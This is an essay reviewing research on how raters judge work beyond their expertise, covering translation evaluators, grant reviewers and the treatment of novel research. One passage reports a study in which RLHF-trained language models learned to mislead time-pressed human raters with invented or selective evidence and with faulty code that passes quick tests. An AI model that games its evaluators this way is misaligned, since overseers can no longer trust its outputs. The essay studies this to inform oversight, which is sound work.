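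Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, asked psychology students and academics to rate a short research abstract on a seven-point scale. When told that it came from a student's thesis, the students gave it 4.42 on average and the academics 3.96. Some versions gave contradictory numbers for a statistical test, but this error made no detectable difference to the ratings overall.

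The students were therefore more generous, but there is no ground truth to show which group was closer to the right mark. The academics may expect more of a thesis. If the error should have lowered the score, the academics, who made up 687 of the 800 participants, were also too generous on that point.

### People who rate machine output

Machine translation was one of the first fields in which AI output became good enough for the raters' own skill to matter. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the results of a 2020 translation contest in which crowd workers had scored machine and human translations. Professional translators read the same translations in the context of the whole document and marked every error. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and they clearly preferred the human translations.

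Linguists had deliberately reworded a set of German translations, using synonyms and different sentence structures. The professionals ranked these above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked them low. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because those are easier to check. A reader who matches a translation to the original phrase by phrase finds fewer matches when a skilled translator has recast the sentence. If this is right, the crowd workers marked down good work because it was unfamiliar, much as Dunning's participants did with correct answers that differed from their own.

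However, the professionals listed specific errors, while the crowd workers gave an overall score, so some of the disagreement may disappear when both groups follow the same procedure. The translation systems are also long out of date, so the study is better evidence of how raters behave than of how today's machines compare with human translators.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite error. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences determine the rewards a model receives. The researchers had small models answer questions about long passages and write programs, both before and after this training. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers.

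After the training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. On the reading questions, the trained models sometimes cited invented or selective evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that a hurried rater would try.

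The time limit made the raters weaker judges of these particular outputs, though not necessarily weaker than the models in general. With unlimited time, many of them could have read the whole passage or tested the program thoroughly. Most commercial raters also work under time pressure. The experiment shows that outputs can become more convincing without becoming more correct. But the models were small ones from 2023, far behind current systems, and the experiment can't show how often people accept errors from a model that is much better at the task than they are.

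Newer models have narrowed some of the differences between expert and lay opinion. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of 50 award-winning authors with imitations by graduates of creative writing programmes. Readers didn't know which was which. When the models had only instructions and examples, readers with expert training strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers were divided.

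The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. After this training, the experts preferred the AI writing, and lay readers shifted in the same direction. The gap between expert and lay raters therefore depends on the writing being judged as well as on the raters, so a calibration based on one generation of models may not hold for the next. Literary quality has no answer key, so the experts' preference is the best available standard here, but lay readers who disagree may just have different tastes.

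### When unskilled judges dismiss, admire or fail to distinguish

Dunning told Nautilus that people should worry most about misjudging a performance when doing the task and judging it take nearly the same skill, as in logic. But in golf, even a terrible player can see when a shot goes badly wrong. The experiments described here mostly concern work without such obvious signs of failure.

When people judge work above their own skill, the direction of their errors seems to depend on whether they have a competing answer. The participants who marked logic tests had just solved the problems themselves, and they rejected correct answers that contradicted theirs. The crowd workers could compare the translation with the original text. Eriksson's readers had no view of their own about the equation, so they could only decide how much to trust it, and many gave credit for it. Whether the judge has a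 competing answer may also explain why weak AI judges rejected correct short answers but accepted flawed steps in proofs.

People who have no strong reason to doubt a statement tend to accept it. In a talk published as Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, Dunning described an experiment with scientific headlines. One group judged whether statements such as "Pure alcohol contains more calories than fat" were true, and another judged their opposites. If 70% of people call a statement true, only 30% should call its opposite true, so the two figures should average 50%. For most statements, the average was well above 50%.

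Dunning also measured the participants' general knowledge of science. More knowledgeable people were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. On tasks like this, a lack of skill lowers the true negative rate more than the true positive rate, which leads to overrating.

Judges can compress scores whenever they see only part of what separates good work from bad, even when there is no competing answer or impressive style. The lay readers of literary imitations may be an example. Judges who use their own answers as a key also compress scores, but they lower the scores of the best work far more than they raise those of the worst.

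A person may make all of these errors while reading one document. A doctor reviewing a medical paper might reject a correct but unfamiliar diagnosis, admire a statistical method that makes no sense, and fail to notice that one of two competently written case reports is much better reasoned. The doctor's average error depends on how much of the paper they have an opinion about.

This account is a conjecture, because the experiments differ in much more than whether the judge had a competing answer. Logic tests, translations and research abstracts require different skills, and the studies used different scoring methods. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign raters to two groups, give both groups the same difficult questions and answers, and have one group solve the questions first. If the account is right, that group would reject more correct answers and accept fewer wrong ones.

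## Grant and peer reviewers judging outside their own expertise

Scientists who review grant proposals often have to score work outside their own specialism. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied a real grant competition and found that scores rose with *intellectual distance*, which is how far a proposal's subject lies from the reviewer's expertise. If judges mark down what they don't understand, scores should have fallen as this distance grew.

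### A competition with randomly assigned reviewers

An American medical school invited proposals for research on diseases of the endocrine system, the glands that produce hormones. In the first round, the school asked only for ideas, set out in about six pages by a single author. It offered twelve winners $2,500 each and a better chance at $1 million of grants in the second round, and it received 150 proposals.

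The reviewers were 142 researchers at the school. Roughly a third had published on endocrine disease, a third had not but had a co-author who had, and a third had no such connection to the field. They averaged 101 publications each, about ten times as many as the applicants. Boudreau and colleagues gave each reviewer a random set of 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. The process was triple-blind, so reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them, and applicants did not know who their reviewers were. Each reviewer scored a proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

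To measure distance, a librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index articles. The researchers then counted how many of each reviewer's own papers carried each term. If p is the proposal's list of ones and zeros and r is the reviewer's list of counts, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

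similarity = (p · r) / (|p| × |r|)

Suppose a proposal has terms A and B, and a reviewer has written three papers on A and four on C. Their counts for A, B and C are (1, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 4), so their cosine similarity is 3/(1.41 × 5), or about 0.42. Boudreau and colleagues ranked all the proposal-reviewer pairs by similarity and expressed each pair's distance as a percentile, from closest to most distant.

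Scores rose steadily with the distance between a reviewer's expertise and the proposal, by 1.1 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. Reviewers who had never published on endocrine disease scored proposals a further 0.36 points higher. In a stricter analysis, which compared each reviewer's scores for closer and more distant proposals and adjusted for how well each proposal did overall, the estimated effect of distance was 0.86 points, give or take about 0.65. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so the specialists' harsher scores can't be explained by their having received worse proposals.

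### Why specialists marked lower

Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave higher scores on average to proposals further from their own expertise, with no detectable change in how widely the scores scattered. They therefore rejected two explanations. If distance only made reviewers less certain, their scores would scatter more widely around the same average. If uncertainty also made them cautious about risk, they would score distant proposals lower. A third explanation is that reviewers fall back on an expected mark when the work is hard to assess. This could raise the scores of distant proposals if the expected mark were too generous, but it would also make scores bunch together as distance grew, and there is no clear sign of that in the data.

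The scores give some evidence against the idea that specialists mark down their rivals out of self-interest. If they did, their harshness should be concentrated on the very closest proposals, especially novel ones that threaten their own work. But scores rose in a straight line with distance, and closeness had no detectable extra effect on novel proposals. The test on novel proposals was weak, because it used only 689 of the scores and had a margin of error of about two points either way. The consistency between reviewers is more persuasive, since the estimates imply that nearly all of them scored distant proposals higher, whereas rivalry would presumably affect some people much more than others.

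Boudreau and colleagues conclude that specialists see more faults in proposals. Applicants explain why the disease is serious and the approach promising, so any competent reader can see these merits. A reader needs more knowledge to notice that the proposed measurement is unreliable or that a similar trial has already failed. Specialists therefore give credit for much the same strengths as outsiders do, but take off more for weaknesses.

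This explanation is an inference from the scores, since the researchers did not count the faults that each reviewer noticed. They compared a ranking based on the reviewer closest in expertise to each proposal with one based on all its reviewers. The average proposal moved 32 places out of 150 between the two rankings, while a random shuffle would have moved it about 50. Some of that movement is noise, because a single reviewer's score is unreliable. But when the researchers removed part of the noise from the specialists' scores, the two rankings differed more on the best proposals. This suggests that the specialists were responding to differences that the larger group missed.

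Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found the same pattern in ordinary grant reviewing. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Administrators had chosen the reviewers for their expertise, and the reviewers knew the applicants' names. Each reviewer rated both the application and their own expertise from 1 to 5. The most expert reviewers were 0.84 points harsher than the least expert, even though nearly all the reviewers worked in or close to the application's field.

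Self-ratings of expertise are a weaker measure than a publication record, because a confident person may both claim more expertise and mark more severely. Most of these reviewers assessed only one or two applications, so the study could not compare each reviewer's marks for work closer to and further from their own field, as Boudreau and colleagues did.

### Proposals that were new to everyone

A proposal can be unfamiliar to the whole field, not just to a particular reviewer. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of subject terms that had never appeared together in about 21 million indexed articles. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic, format and the applicant's record. Most of this drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. At the lower end of the range, more novelty raised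 scores.

The researchers suggest that reviewers misread very new ideas because they interpret them using existing knowledge that no longer fits. The same reviewers could therefore be lenient towards work from a field they don't know, but harsh towards work so new that no one has expertise in it.

The evidence on novelty is much weaker than the evidence on distance. An experimenter can randomly assign reviewers but can't vary the novelty of a given proposal. Boudreau and colleagues used the 689 scores for which they had details of the applicants, and at 14 scores per proposal these cover only about fifty proposals. The result also depends on the adjustments. Without them, the most novel proposals scored only 0.25 points lower, which could be chance. Very novel projects may also be less likely to succeed, as Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge.

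### Leniency and accuracy

The reviewers in the medical school's competition were more lenient towards work outside their expertise. But nobody measured the proposals' true quality, so the specialists may have been too harsh, the outsiders too generous, or both.

Leniency is how high a judge's marks are on average, and accuracy is how closely the marks follow the quality of the work. Suppose three proposals deserve 3, 5 and 8. A specialist who gives them 2, 4 and 7 is harsh, but adding one point to each mark corrects the error. An outsider who gives them 6, 7 and 6 is lenient, and no such adjustment would show which proposal is best. If the same people score every proposal, a reviewer's leniency does not affect the ranking. If different people score different proposals, a mediocre proposal can win because it was assigned lenient reviewers from other fields.

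Stricter reviewers may be more accurate. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers who rated many applications were stricter and more reliable than those who rated few. But in Gallo and colleagues' data, pairs of highly expert reviewers agreed about which applications deserved funding no more often than less expert pairs did.

The economist Danielle Li measured leniency and accuracy separately at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, analysed 93,558 applications for the agency's main type of research grant. Leaving out the control variables, the calculation was:

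chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × (quality × closeness)

If c is positive, committees favour applicants close to their members over equally good applicants who are not, which Li calls bias. If d is positive, quality affects the decision more when the applicant is close, which means the committee is better informed about close applicants.

For this calculation, Li had to measure the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished some of the research they describe, and they tend to publish it whether or not they win. Li therefore counted citations to papers by the applicant that matched the application's title and came out within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

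Li counted an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists are cited more, so Li compared applicants whom the same number of committee members had cited. The applicants differed in how many of those members were permanent, and permanent members had more influence over the decision than temporary ones.

Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. Decisions also followed quality more closely for these applicants. This improvement was over 50% in Li's 2013 draft, while Gallo and colleagues cite 30% from a 2015 version.

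Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly" outweigh the harm from bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. These reviewers were therefore too favourable to applicants they knew, but including them was still slightly better than excluding them.

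### Checking reviewers against later results

In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) compared individual reviewers' scores with what the projects later produced. They obtained 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They used a language model to measure how similar each proposal's summary was to the reviewer's publications, and counted the most similar quarter of reviewer-proposal pairs as expert evaluations. For an endocrinologist, a proposal on treating pre-diabetes fell in the 99th percentile of similarity, and one on neuronal activity in brain disorders fell in the first.

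Only funded projects have results to measure, so a simple comparison is misleading. Among the funded proposals, those that non-experts scored worst produced more publications than those they scored best. A proposal that wins despite a terrible score probably had something else in its favour, such as another reviewer's enthusiasm, so the finding doesn't mean that bad scores predict success.

Franzoni and colleagues used a correction devised by the economist James Heckman. It first estimates each proposal's chance of funding from its score, the level of competition and other recorded facts. It then estimates how much unrecorded merit a proposal with that chance must have had to win. If z is the strength of the recorded case for funding, and unrecorded merit has a standard deviation of 1, the average unrecorded merit of the winners is

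λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area to the left of z, which equals the chance of funding. Winners that had a 90% chance average 0.2 standard deviations of unrecorded merit, while those that had a 10% chance average 1.75. Including λ when predicting results from scores keeps these unlikely winners from making low scores appear to predict good results.

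The method also needs a variable that affects funding but not the research, in order to separate the two steps. Franzoni and colleagues used the reviewer's workload, which ranged from 1 to 189 applications in a month. They argue that a heavy workload makes decisions noisier without changing the science, which is plausible but can't be fully tested. An analysis without the correction also found that experts' scores predicted results better than non-experts' scores did.

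Across all reviewers, scores did little to predict later results. But projects that an expert placed one fifth lower in the ranking produced about 18% fewer publications and 46% fewer citations. (The paper gives 20% and 63%, which are differences in logarithms treated directly as percentages.) Non-experts' scores had no detectable relation to any of the four outcomes: publications, citations, citations adjusted for field and year, and public attention.

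Experts still made large errors when they gave top scores. Franzoni and colleagues sorted scores and results into five ranks and counted the ranks between them. When experts gave a top score, the project's citations were an average of 2.2 ranks away, compared with 2.0 for non-experts. For low scores, the experts' errors were smaller than the non-experts'. The researchers conclude that experts are accurate about the proposals they reject but tend to overrate the ones they favor.

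The method exaggerates the size of the errors because it ranked scores against all applicants but could rank results only among the winners. A perfect reviewer who gave every future winner a top score would still be off by an average of two ranks, because the winners' results fill all five ranks. The gap between experts and non-experts, only about a quarter of a rank, is therefore more informative than either group's error alone. The claim that experts are accurate when they say no is even less certain, since just 14 of their 682 scores for funded projects were in the bottom two ranks.

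Citations are also an imperfect measure of a project's worth. Well-known authors and popular subjects attract more of them, while a careful study that rules out a treatment may save lives without being cited often. Experts may have valued such work for reasons that citation counts don't reflect. Adjusting for field and year removes only some of these distortions.

### Why the direction differs

Reviewers with closer expertise were harsher in two of these studies and more favourable in the other two. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, experts were more favourable than non-experts, with their scores having an average rank of 2.85 compared with 3.01, where 1 is best.

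| Study | Assignment of reviewers | Applicant's name | Meaning of "close" | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Random | Hidden | Shared subject terms | Lower scores |
| Gallo and colleagues | By expertise | Visible | Self-rated expertise | Lower scores |
| Franzoni and colleagues | By expertise | Visible | Similar text | Slightly better scores |
| Li | By expertise | Visible | Reviewer has cited applicant | More likely to win funding |

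The definition of closeness probably explains much of Li's result. Reviewers tend to cite work they find useful, so a reviewer who has cited an applicant is likely to think well of them, whereas a reviewer can know a subject without approving of everyone who works on it. Social ties can have a similar effect. In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) found that reviewers for the journal *PLOS ONE* favoured authors close to them in the co-author network, by about 0.11 points per step.

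Blinding prevents reviewers from favouring people they know, but it can't explain the whole difference, because Gallo and colleagues found that experts were harsher even when they could see applicants' names. Names seemed to matter somewhat in their data. Expertise had less effect on the scores that senior reviewers gave, and on those that senior applicants received, perhaps because a good track record made up for faults in the application.

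How funders assign reviewers could explain the Novo Nordisk Foundation result. Funders choose committee members to cover the main areas of a field, so mainstream proposals are more likely to reach an expert. If those proposals are also better, experts will give higher scores without being more lenient. Random assignment rules out this explanation in the medical school's competition.

Committees may also change reviewers' incentives. In the two studies where closeness helped applicants, the reviewers sat on committees that divided money between subjects, so they could gain by promoting their own subject. In the other two, reviewers worked alone and never met to decide on funding. This explanation fits all four results, but with so few studies it is only a conjecture.

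### Is an outside specialist a weaker judge?

A specialist from another field lacks some of the knowledge needed to check a proposal's claims. Franzoni and colleagues give the example of a proposal that describes its method as the best available. A reviewer who doesn't know the method has to take that claim on trust. A reviewer who knows the method but not the field can judge whether it would work, but not whether other groups are already trying something better. Eriksson's readers were in a similar position when they gave credit for an equation they couldn't check, as were the weak AI judges that accepted flawed steps in proofs.

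A reviewer from outside the field would probably write a worse proposal than the applicant did, so they are a weaker judge for this task, though they may be more capable in most other respects. The medical school's reviewers were far more experienced than the applicants and knew from their own work how experiments fail and how researchers oversell them. A less capable AI model may lack both this general skill and the specialist knowledge.

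The competition is therefore good evidence about able judges who lack specialist knowledge, but much weaker evidence about judges who are less able in every way. Boudreau and colleagues note that they did not study lay people or researchers from very distant fields. Such judges might be even more lenient, or might give everything a middling mark.

General ability does not seem to make up for missing knowledge. Franzoni and colleagues also found that scores from reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* influenced funding decisions more than other reviewers' scores did, but did not predict the projects' results any better.

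## How reviewers treat novel research

The most novel proposals in the medical school's grant competition scored worse than similar but less novel ones. Many scientists would expect this. A 2023 report by UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, lists a tendency to avoid risk and novelty among the key problems of peer review. But evidence from journals partly contradicts this view, and a novel project can deserve a low score.

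### Measuring novelty

Most measures of novelty treat a new idea as a new combination of old ones. For published papers, researchers usually look at which journals a paper cites together. Grant proposals often have no usable reference list, so researchers compare their subject terms or wording instead. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), for example, measures how much a proposal's text differs from the text of earlier projects funded by the same division of the US National Science Foundation.

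Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, paired up all the journals in a paper's references and kept the pairs that no paper since 1980 had cited together. They gave each new pair a weight and added up the weights:

novelty = sum of (1 − similarity) over all new pairs

Two journals are similar if papers tend to cite them alongside the same other journals. Suppose earlier papers cited journal A together with journals C, D and E 3, 0 and 5 times, and cited journal B with them 6, 2 and 3 times. The cosine similarity of A and B is 33/(5.83 × 7), or 0.81, so the first paper to cite A and B together gains only 0.19 in novelty.

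Wang and colleagues illustrate the measure with a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a slicing device inside an electron microscope. The microscope scans a block of tissue, the device shaves off a thin layer, and the microscope scans again, which lets researchers trace connections between nerve cells. The paper cites 19 journals, which form 171 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, and each paired *Nature Materials* with a journal from neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. The paper's total of 5.79 put it in the top 1% of its field.

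An older measure, by Brian Uzzi and colleagues, looks for rare pairs as well as new ones. It compares how often papers cite two journals together with how often they would if references were shuffled at random:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

If papers cite two journals together 40 times in a year, and shuffling the citations gives an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, then z is −3 and the pair is unusual. A paper's novelty depends on its most unusual pairs (the 10th percentile of its z-scores), and its conventionality depends on the median z-score. A paper can therefore be both highly novel and highly conventional if most of its pairs are common and a few are unusual.

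Both measures miss new ideas that don't show up in a paper's references. A paper that overturns a theory while citing only the usual journals scores zero on the first measure, as did 89% of the papers Wang and colleagues examined. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) mentions interviews with researchers who wrote landmark papers on citation analysis. The researchers said that their ideas had come from practical problems and conversations with colleagues, and that the references mainly put the ideas in context.

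Bornmann and colleagues checked both measures against tags, such as "new finding", that biomedical experts had given to recommended papers. When the Uzzi-type score rose by one standard deviation, the expected number of "new finding" tags rose by 7.5%. Wang and colleagues' score matched expectations for only some of the tags, and Bornmann and colleagues advise against relying on it.

Experts' opinions are an imperfect standard too. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) uses 200 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers rated technical novelty. These were the 100 rated highest and the 100 rated lowest among papers on which the reviewers agreed. Of the 200, 93.5% were either rated high and accepted or rated low and rejected. Novelty may have got the papers accepted, or reviewers may call a paper novel when they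 like it. The same doubt applies to newer tools, such as the winner of a competition described in *AI identifies scientific novelty*, in which entrants had to predict experts' novelty ratings of 100,000 papers.

### What happens to novel papers

Wang and colleagues followed 661,643 papers published in 2001 for 15 years. The table compares highly novel papers (the top 1% in each field) with papers that had no new journal pairs. The figures allow for differences in field, number of references and authorship.

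| Outcome | Highly novel papers compared with non-novel ones |
|---|---|
| Average citations | 16% higher |
| Odds of being in the most cited 1% | 57% higher |
| Odds of being in the least cited 10% | 15% higher |
| Odds of being in the top 1% for citations from other fields | 95% higher |
| Odds of being in the top 1% for citations from their own field | No detectable difference |
| Impact factor of the journal (its average citations per recent paper) | 17% lower |

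Highly novel papers were also less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first two years, and more likely only from the fourth year on. They were at a disadvantage in their own fields for seven years. Since reviewers usually come from a paper's own field, this suggests that the people who judge novel work are slow to see its value. But citations measure use, and other scientists may need years to build on a new method even if they see its value immediately.

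The lower impact factors are weaker evidence of a penalty. Before any adjustment, novel papers appeared in journals with higher impact factors than other papers did. Wang and colleagues also had no data on rejections, so they could not tell whether leading journals turned novel papers down or researchers sent them elsewhere. Their novelty measure also counts a new pair only if another paper reuses it within three years. This excludes some combinations that nobody took up, which probably makes novel work look more successful than it is.

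In *Bias against scientific novelty*, Liang, Mao and Li (2022) found that journals took longer to process the more novel papers in a set of 700,000 publications. The delay could mean that reviewers resisted these papers or checked them more carefully.

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*). Of the 808 that were eventually published, the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers. On the whole, though, the journals judged well. Papers with worse reviews received fewer citations, and so did papers that editors rejected without review.

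The 14 rejections are not very surprising, because the three journals published only 62 of the manuscripts, or about 8% of those that were eventually published. If the journals had chosen papers by lottery, they would still have rejected all 14 about one time in three. The 12 rejections without review were not unusual either, since at least one of the journals rejected about three-quarters of all the manuscripts that way. The result suggests that the journals were good at spotting weak papers but no better than chance at spotting the very best. It can't show that they did worse than chance, as they would have if they had penalized outstanding work.

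Siler and colleagues also didn't measure novelty. A paper may be highly cited because it describes a useful method, and a general medical journal may reject an excellent laboratory study because few of its readers are laboratory scientists. But publication in a leading journal brings a paper extra attention, and the 14 became the most cited without it.

### Submissions to 49 journals

*Is novel research worth doing* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether journals reject novel work, using editorial records for 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. The study measured novelty with the Uzzi method.

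The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts overall. After adjustment for features such as the number of references, they accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Conventionality made a larger difference, with a gap of 19.9 points between the most and least conventional fifths. Papers that were both novel and conventional generally did best. *Cell* was an exception and preferred unconventional papers.

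Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Reviewers' recommendations had little relation to novelty across the whole sample, although at the physics journals the most novel fifth of papers was 5.8 points more likely to get a positive review. Among papers that reviewers had liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 points more often than the least novel, and at *Cell* 18.1 points more often. Editors at *Science* also rejected about 80% of submissions without review, according to the University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends in top science journals*.

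Missing papers are the main weakness of the study by Teplitskiy and colleagues. They calculated novelty from published reference lists, so they had to leave out rejected manuscripts that they couldn't trace to a later publication. At *Cell*, they failed to trace 46% of the rejected manuscripts and only 5% of the accepted ones. If a journal received 100 novel papers and 100 conventional ones and accepted 20 of each, its true acceptance rate would be 20% for both. But if researchers could trace only 40 of the rejected novel papers and 50 of the rejected conventional ones, the rates would appear to be 33% for novel papers and 29% for conventional ones, a false preference for novelty of nearly five percentage points.

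Nobody knows whether rejected novel papers are harder to trace. Teplitskiy and colleagues had the original files for some *Cell* submissions, and novelty at submission predicted acceptance among those submissions too. Even if the missing papers account for some of the apparent preference for novelty, the records show no sign of the strong penalty many scientists expect.

### Novelty and risk in grant funding

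Grant reviewers judge a plan, while journal reviewers judge finished work. In a theory by Gross and Bergstrom, which Teplitskiy and colleagues cite, this difference alone could lead fair reviewers to reject a surprising idea as a proposal but welcome it as a paper. An idea can surprise reviewers only if they doubted it beforehand, and that doubt counts against the proposal.

Suppose reviewers think a surprising hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true and an ordinary one has an 80% chance. A proposal to test the surprising one looks like a poor bet. Now suppose both hypotheses are tested, and each test gives results that are 20 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the reviewers' confidence rises from 10% to 69% for the surprising hypothesis and from 80% to 99% for the ordinary one. The surprising paper changes their minds far more, so a journal that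 wants to publish discoveries will prefer it.

The data on grants are mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a study of the European Research Council by Veugelers and colleagues, in which applicants with a record of risky publications were less likely to win funding. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) found no statistical relation between a proposal's novelty and its chance of funding at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The paper presents this as support for the view that funders choose conventional ideas, but the result does not show that novel proposals were penalised.

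Some of the confusion comes from treating novelty and risk as the same thing. A scientist who applies a reliable technique to a question nobody has asked is doing novel but fairly safe work, while another attempt at a famous unsolved problem can be risky without being novel. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking*, separated the two in data on 103,164 grant periods funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2015, and examined which grants were renewed.

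Azoulay and Greenblatt measured a grant's risk in four ways: whether its papers were mostly either hits or flops, whether they disrupted earlier work, whether the scientist had moved away from their own previous research, and whether the scientist had moved away from what others in the field were studying. A little under half of grants won renewal. On every measure, the riskiest tenth won renewal less often than the safest tenth, by 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points. More novel grants, however, won renewal more often. The penalty for risk was larger for new investigators and tended to be larger in more novel research.

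These grants had all been funded once already, so the riskiest ideas may be missing from the data. The measures also rely on what the first grant produced. A committee that refuses to renew a grant after several failures may be responding to those failures rather than avoiding risk.

### When a lower score is the right score

Suppose a conventional project has a 60% chance of a result worth 5 units, a novel one has a 20% chance of a result worth 10, and either is worth nothing if it fails. Their expected values are 3 and 2, so a reviewer who fully understands both should score the novel project lower. If the novel result would be worth 20, the project's expected value is 4, and scoring it lower underrates it. But if the funder asked only how likely each project was to succeed, the lower score would be right in both cases.

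A penalty for novelty is misrating only if it is larger than the work's prospects justify, given what the score is supposed to measure. Common explanations for the penalty are that reviewers misunderstand novel work, that they correctly expect it to fail more often, or that they dislike risk so much that they turn down good gambles. Under the second explanation, a score that reflects expected value is accurate.

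To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter could help some reviewers understand the idea better, or a funder could compare the later results of novel and conventional projects that narrowly won funding.

| Explanation | Penalty after reviewers understand the idea better | Average results of novel projects that only just won |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Shrinks | Better than conventional ones |
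| Correct expectation of failure | Remains | About the same |
| Dislike of risk | Remains | Better, but with more failures |

A test of whether reviewers demand more of novel work has to compare novel and conventional projects near the cut-off. If reviewers do demand more, then among the projects that just pass, the novel ones will be better. An average over all winners can mislead because it includes projects that would have won under any standard. For the same reason, the extra citations that Wang and colleagues found for published novel papers don't show that journals should accept more novel work. The rejected novel papers may have been much worse than the published ones.

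Azoulay and Greenblatt come closest to checking reviewers' judgments against later results. Among grants that won renewal, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often. This suggests that committees held riskier grants to a higher bar than necessary. But the comparison covers all the renewed grants, not just those near the cutoff, and disruptive work may attract more patent citations whatever the bar.

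The evidence that reviewers penalize novel work because they misunderstand it is mixed. Misunderstanding should make reviewers disagree more about novel papers, since some will grasp the idea and others won't, but Teplitskiy and colleagues found about the same disagreement at every level of novelty. However, their reviewers read finished results, which might clear up much of the confusion that a proposal leaves. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) studied the medical school's competition in *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* and could link only a minority of the novelty penalty to doubts about feasibility. That counts somewhat against the idea that reviewers penalize novel work mainly because they correctly expect it to fail, though a feasible project can still turn out to be wrong.

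Experiments on how reviewers treat risk have had conflicting results. Gallo and Schmaling had 605 grant reviewers score an imaginary proposal based on another reviewer's comments (*Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*). Each participant saw a standard version and one with an added risk. The odds of a worse score were about 22 times as high when the comments mentioned a lack of pilot studies, and 15 times as high when the added risk was an investigator with little experience of leading research. The true ratios could be several times smaller or larger, but the effect was clearly strong. In the journal version, *Peer review* (2022), these risks predicted scores better than the proposal's strengths did.

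A missing pilot study is a good reason to expect failure, so the experiment can't distinguish sensible caution from a dislike of risk. The researchers used a personality test of openness to experience as a stand-in for risk tolerance, but its results didn't predict the scores.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, varied both the average and the spread of reviewers' scores. Scientists tended to prefer projects that divided the reviewers, whereas a dislike of risk should have led them to prefer projects that every reviewer rated about the same. The preference was strongest among those with the most expertise on a proposal, and tighter budgets weakened it but did not remove it. This is the best evidence here against a simple dislike of risk, although a project can divide reviewers without being likely to fail, and the scientists were not awarding real grants.

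Review committees may be more cautious than their individual members. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in two grant competitions, in which 369 reviewers made 761 evaluations of 97 projects. After scoring a project, each reviewer saw other scores, which the researchers had set higher or lower than the reviewer's own, and could then change their score. Lower scores influenced reviewers more than higher scores that differed from their own by a similar amount. Reviewers who saw lower scores looked for weaknesses, while those who saw higher ones wrote shorter comments and focused less on the proposal itself.

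This asymmetry penalises projects that reviewers disagree about. Suppose two reviewers both give one project a 6, but give another a 4 and an 8. After discussion, the reviewer who gave the 4 raises it by one point and the reviewer who gave the 8 lowers it by two. The second project's average falls from 6 to 5.5, while the first stays at 6. Novel proposals would suffer more than others if they divided reviewers more, which is plausible for grants even though it wasn't true of journal papers. Lane and colleagues did not vary novelty, so their experiments show how a committee could become conservative, but not that novel work in particular loses.

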